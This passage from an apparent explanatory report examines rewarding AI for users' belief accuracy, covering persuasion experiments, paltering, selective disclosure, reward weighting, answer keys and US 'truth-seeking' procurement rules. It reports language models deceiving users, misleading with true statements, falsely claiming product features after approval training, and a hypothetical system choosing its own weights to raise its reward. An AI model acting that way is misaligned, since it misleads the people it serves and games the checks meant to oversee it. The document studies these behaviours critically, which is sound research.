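But a chatbot can also spread false beliefs through conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. With permission to lie, OpenAI's standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them. In a later experiment,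 Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. When another chatbot corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes such conversations persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with models instructed to change their minds. The most effective of eight strategies was telling the model to give many facts and pieces of evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. But it also lowered the share of claims that were accurate, from 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments.

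The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion, and had the system choose from at least 12 candidate replies and send the one predicted to change it most. With open-weight models, this increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the combination of conditions they estimated to be most persuasive, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

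When a user disagrees with the answer key, a belief-accuracy reward resembles this training because both reward changing a belief in a chosen direction, whether or not the claims used to change it are true. The political issues had no answer key, but the result suggests that a system trained to move people towards the truth might also make more false claims.

The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, the model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims. If so, a developer could penalize false claims without making the system much less persuasive.

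### The case for epistemic paternalism

Long before chatbots, philosophers debated whether it is acceptable to manage people's beliefs for their own good. Alvin Goldman named the practice in his 1991 article *Epistemic Paternalism*. In one of his main examples, a judge may keep a defendant's previous convictions from jurors because the jurors would give them too much weight. Jurors may reach more accurate verdicts with less evidence, even though a perfect reasoner could only benefit from more. Goldman concluded that people who control what others see need not always show them everything, even if truth is the only aim. Whether they should show everything depends partly on how much more they know than their audience.

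Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij went further in a 2013 book, also called *Epistemic Paternalism*. He defines the practice as interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, in order to improve their beliefs. He argues that people are biased and overconfident about their own judgement, so they will often reject help they need. The second experiment by Li and colleagues gives this some support, since telling people about the AI's miscalibration did not improve their decisions.

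Both philosophers mainly defend limits on what information people receive or how they gather it, which differs from defending false statements. The rules of evidence are also public. Jurors know that judges exclude some evidence, lawyers can argue about each exclusion, and a higher court can review it. A user who sees 90% has no reason to suspect that the system's real confidence is 70%.

Exaggeration is also hard to justify under Ahlstrom-Vij's own conditions, which require good evidence that the interference is very likely to leave everyone affected better informed. In the table above, claiming to be certain helps sceptical new users but raises the loss of users who take statements literally from 0.099 to 0.130. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested a display that used one formula for everyone, so it could harm people who already trusted the advice enough. A system could adjust its exaggeration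 for each user, but this would require knowing how much that user trusts it, which Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer.

### Autonomy, consent and error

One objection is that exaggeration undermines autonomy. People should be able to form beliefs by weighing reasons, and a system that exaggerates takes this away from them even when they end up with the right credence. A defender could reply that people want accurate beliefs from an adviser. But exaggeration also makes other beliefs less accurate. A user who comes to put the chance that a supplement works at 20% because a system said it certainly doesn't has a false idea of how strong the evidence is. They may dismiss a good new trial as a mistake, or tell a trusting friend that the matter is settled. The reward misses these effects because it measures only the user's credence in the original claim.

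Consent might answer the objection, but it could also make the exaggeration less effective. Someone who knows they are stubborn could ask a system to overstate its case, as some people set their watches five minutes fast. If they remember agreeing to this, they can discount the exaggeration, just as they would subtract the five minutes. Ten-second pauses and counter-arguments avoid this problem because they can work even when the user knows their purpose.

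The system may also be wrong, and a user's scepticism partly protects them from its mistakes. Suppose the system's confidence in a claim is 75% when the evidence supports only 40%. A user who starts at 50% and moves halfway towards the system's stated confidence reaches 62.5% if it reports 75%, for an expected Brier loss of 0.29. If it exaggerates to 100%, the user reaches 75% and the expected loss is 0.36. Users may also have information that the system lacks. In the data that Vodrahalli and colleagues used to model people's behaviour, participants were right between 64% and 73% of the time before they saw any advice. A developer who treats all resistance to advice as a bias to overcome would discard some of this knowledge.

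### What an honesty requirement costs

A developer can keep the belief-accuracy reward but allow the system to pursue it only through honest statements. The system could choose which evidence to explain, how to explain it and when to suggest a pause, but it would have to state its actual confidence. It should also use only methods that the user could endorse and that would still work if the user knew about them. Displaying false confidence fails this test because it works only if the user doesn't know the confidence is false. Anthropic's and OpenAI's honesty rules for their models already resemble this restriction. But the honesty requirement has to be strict, because training can still encourage false statements if the penalty is too small.

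In the supplement example, replacing the exaggerated denial with the accurate "20%" raises the user's expected loss from 0.16 to 0.25. But the system could also explain why the larger trials are more reliable than the small favourable one. If this lowered the user's belief from 50% to 35%, the expected loss would fall to about 0.18, recovering three quarters of the difference without deception. The remaining quarter is the extra loss from not deceiving a user who has heard the evidence and remains unconvinced.

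Costello and colleagues came close to measuring this loss in one of their 2026 experiments, where they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued against conspiracy theories, belief fell by 11.0 points, compared with 12.9 when it was allowed to lie, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When it argued for them, belief rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 when it was allowed to lie. So requiring honesty reduced the model's ability to mislead people much more than its ability to correct them.

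The comparison probably understates how much can be lost by requiring honesty, because the model made few false claims against the theories even when it was free to lie (4.5%, compared with 4.0% under the instruction). The participants were also unsure about the theories from the start, so the result may not apply to people who distrust the system or hold a firm opposing view. The model could still do harm under the instruction, because people came away believing the theories more even though most of its claims in favour of them were now accurate.

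## Selective disclosure: misleading with true statements

Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, and belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points on average. That average includes the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. In those, it often started by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, belief rose by between seven and eight points, which was 64% of the rise when the model was free to lie. Only 6% of its claims were false. The researchers think the model was paltering, which means using true statements to mislead.

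A speaker can mislead with true statements by leaving facts out, putting favourable facts first, dwelling on favourable facts or describing unfavourable ones mildly. A speaker can also choose what to investigate so that unfavourable facts never come up.

### Brevity and strategic omission

Every usable answer leaves something out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a doctor who would have to put a patient through four years of medical training to explain his ulcer research fully. A short answer is misleading when it omits a fact that would have noticeably changed what the listener believes or does.

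Suppose two of ten trials found that the cold supplement works. The very short summary "Two of ten trials found a benefit" leaves a reader with roughly the belief they would have formed by reading all ten. A detailed and accurate account of one favourable trial, like reply D in the original example, is longer but misleads the reader much more.

An omission is strategic if the speaker would have mentioned the same fact had it supported the opposite conclusion. A single answer rarely shows whether an omission was strategic, because an honest system with limited space can also leave out the wrong facts. Strategic omissions are easier to detect by comparing the same system's answers to the same question with and without a reason to favour one side.

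### The prosecutor's investigation

A speaker who chooses what evidence to gather can steer a listener even if he has to report every result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must by law report the full outcome.

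Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation produces an incriminating result for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent. The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty. She does so despite reasoning perfectly and understanding why the prosecutor designed the investigation as he did.

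Her beliefs nevertheless become more accurate. The expected Brier losses are

- with no investigation: 0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21
- with the prosecutor's investigation: 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15
- with an investigation that settles every case: 0

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Wrong verdicts | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 guilty people acquitted | 0.21 |
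| The prosecutor's | 60 | 30 innocent people convicted | 0.15 |
| Complete | 30 | None | 0 |

The prosecutor would pass a test that only checked whether the judge's beliefs improved, even though the judge makes as many mistakes as she did with no investigation. To remove his incentive to withhold evidence, a reward has to keep rising with the accuracy of her beliefs until they are as accurate as the available evidence allows. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that full disclosure is best for a speaker whose payoff is a convex (upward-curving) function of the listener's belief. Expected rewards based on the Brier and log scores have this shape. A system with only this incentive would therefore choose the complete investigation, at least when the listener reasons as well as this judge.

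When a reward for accuracy is combined with another incentive, the outcome depends on their relative weights. If the prosecutor earns 1 point per conviction and loses k times the judge's Brier loss, he averages 0.6 − 0.15k points with his own investigation and 0.3 with the complete one. He will keep steering her unless k is at least 2.

AI systems make similar choices when they decide which databases to search or which products to compare. A retailer's shopping assistant could compare laptops on screen quality and weight, where the retailer's own brand does well, and report every result accurately without checking how long the batteries last.

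### When silence gives the speaker away

Unlike the prosecutor, who can't hide a result once he has it, a seller who already knows the facts can hide them, but he gains nothing by doing so if buyers are suspicious enough. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but can't lie. If he says that a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best by stating the true number.

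Economists call this unravelling. The seller with the fullest box reveals how full it is to set himself apart, then the seller with the next fullest does the same, until buyers assume the worst of any seller who stays silent. Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters.

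The argument holds only if someone can verify the facts. Buyers can count apples, but they can't check a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. Listeners must also know what the speaker could have disclosed. Milgrom's buyer can detect concealment, so he can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer can infer only that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported.

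Users of AI systems are often in a weaker position than either buyer. If an assistant reads 40 web pages and mentions three, the user doesn't know what was on the other 37. If it mentions no side effects, the user can't tell whether there are none, it failed to find them, or it left them out. A buyer also knows that a salesman wants to sell, so he can infer that whatever the salesman leaves out is probably unfavourable. Users may not suspect that a chatbot favours either side. In the first of Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments, people rated a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory as about as unbiased as one arguing against it.

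People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it. These players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough when a player revealed nothing, unless they received repeated feedback. A user who asks a chatbot once about a medicine gets no such feedback.

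### How language models shade the truth

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether a commercial or institutional goal changes how models present fixed facts. Its 160 scenarios, in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, each had three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Twelve model configurations each summarized the facts for the person deciding, once with neutral instructions and once as an employee of an institution that wanted, for example, more people to sign up. The instructions never told the models to mislead anyone.

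The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. With neutral instructions they included 99.3% of the favourable facts and 99.6% of the unfavourable ones, and with a goal they included 98.9% and 98.5%. But with a goal they put favourable facts before unfavourable ones about 11 percentage points more often, and this shift was statistically significant for 11 of the 12 configurations. The wording also changed in all 12, as when a cost of up to $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". Another model scored each passage as 1 if it favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. The average rose by 0.20, which is equivalent to one passage in five changing from neutral to favourable.

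The effect was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero for most models in law. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models shifted least on average, and a reasoning version of DeepSeek v4 shifted most. Neither larger size nor a reasoning mode consistently reduced the shift. The models may have omitted little partly because the design gave them only six short facts, which fit easily into a summary. A system choosing from hundreds of search results must leave most of them out. The scores describe the texts and don't measure how far a reader's beliefs would have moved.

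Training on approval can make paltering more common. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The models advised shoppers who could see only product prices, and after training they paltered 57.8% more by the paper's measure. An example of paltering from another of the paper's tests is praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.

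Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the benefit people got from their purchases, holding the other kinds constant. The loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, exceeding the loss associated with unsupported claims. This is a correlation, and an AI judge decided what counted as paltering. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters in 70 to 90% of cases, but the humans agreed only weakly with one another. The models also lied outright. When a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, one model claimed the feature was present 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards.

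Selective truths can also mislead AI systems. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged accurate fragments of news about six real events to suggest rumours that none of the fragments established. Twelve of the 14 models that read them accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. One model read that a police officer was present when an attack began and that he later died, and concluded that he was the first victim. A surrogate reader that makes such unsupported inferences could reward or penalise a system for beliefs that a careful person would not have formed.

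### Which rewards detect an omission

Checking statements individually doesn't catch any of this, because each one is true. Requiring every answer to include certain facts would catch some omissions, but the models in the JANUS experiment would have met that requirement almost every time. Hu and colleagues tested a different check, which looks for at least one post that directly supports the conclusion. Telling models the result made their judgements 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. The check can catch a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, but it doesn't detect omitted evidence.

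A belief-accuracy reward does penalize harmful omissions, provided that it scores a question they affect. It should also compare the reader's belief with the best one available:

cost of withholding = expected loss after the answer − expected loss after all the evidence

This loss is 0.15 for the prosecutor's investigation and 0.52 − 0.16, or 0.36, for the reply about one favourable trial. A measure that records only how much beliefs change, such as deceptive regret, gives zero to a speaker whose silence leaves a false belief in place. Subtracting the last term doesn't affect which answer training reinforces, but it is useful for auditing because the difference shows how much more accurate the reader's belief could have been.

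The reward doesn't account for omissions that no scored question covers, as with the medicine leaflet that left out its warning about alcohol. Framing is even harder to score, because there is no correct answer to whether $8,900 is a lot of money.

A belief-accuracy reward can also encourage omission. Suppose the user who began 70% sure of the supplement would end up at 35% after a fair account of all the trials, because the favourable one made too strong an impression. If the system hides that trial, the user ends up at 20%, the probability the evidence supports. The expected Brier loss falls from 0.18 to 0.16, so hiding the trial earns a higher reward. An honesty rule that only forbids false statements would not prevent this, because every statement would still be true. A developer would also have to require a fair account of the evidence, and accept that some users will draw the wrong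 conclusion from it.

### Adding an opposing advocate

Debate offers another remedy, because an opponent can win by mentioning what the other side left out, so the user doesn't have to guess what is missing. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, a corrective conversation lowered belief in the conspiracy theories by 15.4 points, but the second chatbot told people that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. When a speaker misleads using only true statements, an opponent has no false claims to rebut and has to find the missing facts and explain why they matter.

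The opponent therefore needs access to the same evidence. Extra readers who see only the selected facts help much less. Hu and colleagues had five copies of a model read the same posts and vote. They also tried having an AI judge review the posts along with the five copies' reports. Acceptance of the rumours stayed above 50% in both cases.

Both advocates may also want to leave out the same fact. Two retailers' assistants could argue over whose laptop is better without either mentioning that the customer's old one needs only a new battery. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that adding speakers can leave the listener worse off. This can happen when speakers must give something up to disclose a fact, such as space under a word limit, because each may then disclose less if others are also disclosing.

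### When withholding is justified

Some omissions protect people. If a user asks how to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily, a full answer would be harmful because it would make the user's beliefs more accurate. If a manager asks a company's assistant whether an employee is seriously ill, a truthful reply would inform the manager but harm the employee. A reward for belief accuracy would encourage the system to answer both questions. Developers therefore have to exclude such questions from the scoring or penalize the harm enough to outweigh the reward for accuracy.

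A system can withhold information and still be open about doing so. If it says "I won't explain that step," the user knows the answer is incomplete. A partial answer that looks complete hides the omission, and denying that the withheld method exists would be a lie.

However, people can infer a secret from an open refusal, just as they infer the number of apples. If the company's assistant says "no" whenever an employee is healthy and declines to answer only when one is ill, the manager can infer from a refusal that the employee is ill. To protect anyone's privacy, the assistant has to decline in both cases.

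The same applies to a patient who doesn't want to know whether she has inherited an untreatable disease. Suppose the chance that she has inherited it is 50%. Telling her the result would earn an information gain of log 2, or 0.69, but she would rather stay uncertain. If her medical assistant reassures patients with good results and says nothing to the others, its silence raises her credence that she has inherited the disease from 50% to 100% as soon as she understands the policy. The assistant has to ask what she wants before it knows the result and, if she doesn't want to know, stay silent whatever the result is. It should also let her change her mind, because the result may matter more to her later, for example if she decides to have children.

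## Who decides which truths people should hold

Even patients who want every fact can take in only a few. Suppose an AI assistant has time to explain one fact to a patient before a knee operation. Learning the recovery rate would make her beliefs about recovery more accurate by 0.20, measured as a fall in expected Brier loss. Learning the complication rate would make her beliefs about complications more accurate by 0.15. A developer who cares about both questions has to add them up:

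reward = w₁ × (improvement on question 1) + w₂ × (improvement on question 2) + …

With both weights at 1, explaining recovery earns 0.20 and explaining complications earns 0.15, so training teaches the assistant to explain recovery. If the developer doubles the weight on complications, explaining them earns 0.30 and the patient hears about complications instead, although both explanations are true and the scoring rule hasn't changed.

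Equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on how the developer divides up the questions. Suppose the developer replaces the question about complications with one about infections and one about blood clots, and the same fact improves her beliefs about each by 0.15. With equal weights, that fact then earns 0.30. Any question missing from the list has a weight of zero, as with the alcohol warning in the medicine leaflet. When Band and colleagues trained their model on trivia, every quiz question counted equally, so the people who wrote the quiz in effect set the weights.

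The weights matter mainly because the patient's attention is limited. If she could absorb everything, the assistant could tell her both facts.

### Candidates for setting the weights

The simplest rule is to give weight to the topics the user asks about. She knows her own life better than anyone else, and following her questions respects her right to decide what to learn about. But people can't ask about dangers they have never heard of. A patient who asks only how soon she can play tennis will learn nothing about blood clots. Questions can also be based on a mistake, as when the participants in the rule puzzle stated a wrong hypothesis and the chatbot supplied examples that fitted it.

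Another possibility is to weight facts by how much they would improve the user's decisions. If the patient will have the operation unless complications are common, only the complication rate can change her mind, so it should come first even though the recovery rate would improve her beliefs more.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, studied how people balance truthfulness and relevance. They define truthfulness by its effect on the listener's beliefs and relevance by its effect on the listener's actions. In their game, a guide helps a tourist choose a mushroom, whose tastiness is the sum of the values of its colour and pattern. The guide knows these values and can tell the tourist one of them, truthfully or not.

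Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, gave the same game to language models and scored each statement by

λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

Honesty is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Helpfulness is the average value of the mushroom the tourist then picks. A guide with λ = 0 cares only about honesty, and one with λ = 1 cares only about helpfulness.

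In an example based on theirs, a mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its color and pattern. Red is worth 0, green +2 and blue −2, while spots are worth +1, a plain cap 0 and stripes −1. The tourist can choose a red spotted mushroom (+1), a red plain one (0) or a blue striped one (−3). He picks whichever looks best from what he has heard, choosing at random if there is a tie.

| Guide's statement | True? | Helpfulness | Score with λ = 0.3 | Score with λ = 0.8 |
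|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots are +1 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Green is +2 | Yes | −0.67 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| Red is +1 | No | 0.50 | −0.55 | 0.20 |

The first statement is best for any value of λ. Of the other two, the useful falsehood is better than the useless truth when λ is above about 0.63. Sumers and colleagues found that when truthfulness and usefulness conflicted, people made a graded trade-off between them, rather than refusing all falsehoods or caring only about the tourist's choice.

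Liu and colleagues tested seven models, all now old. In the two models they could compare before and after RLHF, the training increased both truthfulness and helpfulness. Asking models to reason before answering usually made them more helpful, often at the expense of honesty. Reasoning raised the estimated λ from 0.68 to 0.90 for the chat version of Llama 2 but barely changed it for GPT-4. In a second experiment, models chose between making a given statement and staying silent. With a neutral prompt and time to reason, GPT-4 Turbo refused to make false statements, however useful they were. It made some false statements when the prompt told it to focus on helpfulness. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore change how a model trades truth against usefulness.

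A developer can avoid rewarding useful falsehoods by scoring the accuracy of the user's beliefs and using decisions only to set how much each belief counts. "Red is +1" would then lose points because it leaves the tourist wrong about red. But the developer also needs to know what the user is trying to achieve, which is easy with mushrooms and hard with a career or a marriage. And some facts matter to people without changing what they do. A dying patient with no treatment left may still want to know how long she has. One vote almost never changes the result of an election, so a system that set weights by decisions alone would give political facts almost no weight.

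The developer could set the weights itself. It can consult doctors, study thousands of conversations and notice that knee patients rarely ask about clots but often wish they had. Outsiders can hold it responsible for any policy it publishes. However, the developer may give little weight to facts that embarrass it or a major customer, and no individual user would notice.

A capable system could instead judge what matters in each conversation. It might see from a patient's medication list that clots are a serious danger for her, which no general policy could anticipate. But a system that sets its own weights can raise its reward by giving the most weight to whatever it teaches best. Here it could decide that recovery is the important question because explaining recovery earns 0.20. Whoever sets the weights therefore shouldn't gain from a high score.

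Regulators already decide how much weight some truths get when they choose which risks a drug leaflet must mention. A public process like this lets the people affected argue about the list before anyone uses it, and courts can review the result. But it is slow, it can neglect the concerns of small groups, and whoever controls the government can use it to promote their own views.

These options can work together. A public rule could require AI to cover a few essentials, such as serious risks, while the user's questions and decisions determine most of the rest. The developer would still have to decide the remaining cases, and should publish how it does so.

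### Answer keys for disputed questions

The reward also needs an answer key. Quizzes, events and expert consensus can supply one for settled questions, but people argue about political questions for different reasons. Take a city that has raised its minimum wage:

- How many restaurant jobs did the city lose in the following year?
- Did the higher wage cause the loss?
- Is it worth losing some jobs to raise the pay of everyone who keeps theirs?

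The first is a dispute about a fact. People may distrust the available figures, but better records could settle it. Until then, a developer can leave the question out of training.

On the second question, economists may accept the same figures and still disagree about which comparison cities to use. If the developer writes "yes" in the answer key, a proper scoring rule rewards the system most when readers are certain of "yes", even if 40% of economists disagree. The developer could instead draw an economist at random each time and use that person's answer. If 60% say yes, the expected log score is highest when readers give "yes" a 60% probability, so they would learn how divided the experts are. But the share of experts who believe a claim is not the probability that it is true, and someone still has to decide who counts as an expert.

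The third question is about values, so evidence cannot settle it. A developer who puts an answer to it in the answer key is training the system to convert people to that answer. The developer can instead score whether readers understand the positions, for example by testing whether they can predict how supporters and opponents would answer further questions. Those predictions can be marked right or wrong.

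### The American rules on "truth-seeking"

The United States government has set standards of this kind for the AI it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. This requirement is closer to what Evans and colleagues call truthfulness than to the ability to question one's own beliefs. "Ideological neutrality" forbids models from manipulating answers in favour of dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

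The order's three examples of bias raise different problems. An image model got a fact wrong when it changed the race of the Founding Fathers. Another model treated similar requests differently when it celebrated the achievements of other races but refused to celebrate those of white people. A third made a judgement about values when it told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

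The order's definition of DEI also mixes these categories. It includes the suppression of facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers can test whether employers treat identical applications differently according to the applicant's apparent race. A developer who reads the definition broadly might avoid reporting the results of such tests, which would conflict with the order's own requirement for accuracy.

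In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply the order. He repeated both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and had to give staff a way to report model answers that broke the principles. Vendors must supply basic documents about a model, and an agency may ask for the instructions the model runs on, the results of bias tests and details of any changes made to comply with the laws of other governments. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

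Agencies have since moved in different directions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued its own contract clause in late September 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The Pentagon kept both principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October 2026 gave its buyers model contract language and told them compliance was mandatory.

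Critics object mainly to the discretion this gives officials. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomes GSA's changes and sees them as a sign of how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears officials could use the phrase to reject whatever they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause is less open to political abuse but could still be abused.

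The government has also proposed a policy that would apply to AI it doesn't buy. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, proposed to treat some politically motivated changes to chatbots' answers as unfair or deceptive. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that this could cover companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups. The FTC (2026) argued that Colorado's AI law appears to force companies to change their models' output to suit the state's ideology. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, reply that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Colorado and the FTC could each say that their policy defends accuracy, and a company subject to both would need to know whose standard of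 accuracy to apply.

### Measuring political even-handedness

One of the bias tests that Vought mentions uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model for one essay for a higher minimum wage and one against it, then compare their quality.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published in November 2025, described a test of this kind. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with a Claude model grading whether both prompts in a pair were answered equally thoroughly and willingly. Scores for even-handedness ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's own models scored 94% and 95%. Anthropic separately measured how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused to answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published a month earlier, described a test with about 500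 prompts on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. OpenAI graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

These tests can reveal a model that writes a good essay for one party and a half-hearted one for the other, but they don't establish which side is right. A model that invents equally convincing statistics for both essays could score well. On a question where the evidence strongly favours one answer, such as whether vaccines cause autism, equally persuasive essays would leave many readers with less accurate beliefs. The tester also chooses which two positions to pair, and so which views count as the sides of a debate. Neither company measured what readers believed afterwards.

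### Ratings from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, gives no official or company the job of deciding individual disputes. Volunteers write short corrections to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful they are. Wojcik and colleagues described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an early version of the system. In simplified form, the software predicts each rating as

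rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates all of these numbers from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. Approval from people who share a note's slant counts towards the last term, so a note appears publicly only if its helpfulness is high after the software adjusts for slant.

Suppose 900 people from one camp and 100 from the other rate two notes. In the larger camp 95% approve of the first note, and in the smaller camp 15% do, so its overall approval is 87%. The second note has 75% approval in each camp. The first note would win a simple vote, but if the camps were weighted equally, its approval would be only 55% and the second note would win.

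Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on the subject that researchers have checked most carefully. In 2024, Allen and colleagues examined 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that attaching a note cut later reposts by 46%, though reposts don't measure what people believe. But agreement takes time, and most proposed notes never appear. Chuai and colleagues found in 2024 that introducing the system had not clearly reduced engagement with misleading posts, probably because notes usually arrived after a post had already spread.

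A developer could use this kind of rating to build an answer key, or to choose between explanations of a disputed question. It would still reward approval, although a single camp would find it harder to control. Mistakes that both camps share would pass, and a true statement would fail if one camp refused to accept it.

### When many people ask the same few systems

The rewards described so far score one reader at a time, so they miss the danger of many people sharing the same errors. Suppose any source is wrong about a certain kind of question 10% of the time, and three friends each ask one source and go with the majority. If they use three sources whose errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all ask the same system, they are all wrong 10% of the time, and none of them can correct the others. Each friend's own source is wrong 10% of the time in both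 cases, so a reward that averages over individual readers is the same. A developer looking only at that reward couldn't tell whether people are able to correct one another or are all making the same mistakes.

The weights given to different truths spread in the same way. If every clinic's assistant explains recovery and none mentions clots, a patient can't learn about clots from the person beside her in the waiting room. Errors may also become harder to find over time, because experts who learn from the systems help form the consensus that developers then use as the answer key.

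Using several systems helps only if they make different errors. Carro and colleagues found that juries of different models were better than juries of copies of one model at abandoning wrong answers, which suggests that this variety matters. But companies that train on much the same text and grade with the same answer keys may produce systems that share many errors. A government could increase the overlap further by requiring systems to meet a single standard before they can be sold.

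Concentration also has advantages. A developer who finds an error in a widely used system can correct it for everyone at once, whereas a false rumour that has spread among thousands of people has to be corrected many times. People also relied on a few textbooks and broadcasters long before chatbots, but anyone could open the same textbook and check it, while a chatbot's answers vary from one private conversation to the next.

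### Why approval is not a neutral alternative

A developer cannot avoid these choices by training on approval and letting users decide, because approval training also shapes beliefs, as the experiments with sycophantic chatbots showed. It also gives some truths more weight than others, although nobody writes the weights down. Truths that users like to hear count for more than those they resent, and people who rate often count for more than people who never do. If the knee patient rates good news about recovery higher, the assistant will learn to talk about recovery, just as it did with equal weights. Statement rewards involve similar choices, because a developer has to decide which claims to check and against which sources.

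So every reward affects what people believe, but the risks differ. When an AI is rewarded for approval, nobody has to choose the answer that users end up believing, and the AI pushes users in different directions depending on their existing opinions. An answer key pushes everyone toward the same answers, so a company or government that wants to change what millions of people believe need only edit the key. But if the developer publishes the answer key and the list of weights, outsiders can inspect them. They could find the line that gives complications half the weight of recovery and ask who chose it, which they can't do with a preference implicit in millions of ratings.
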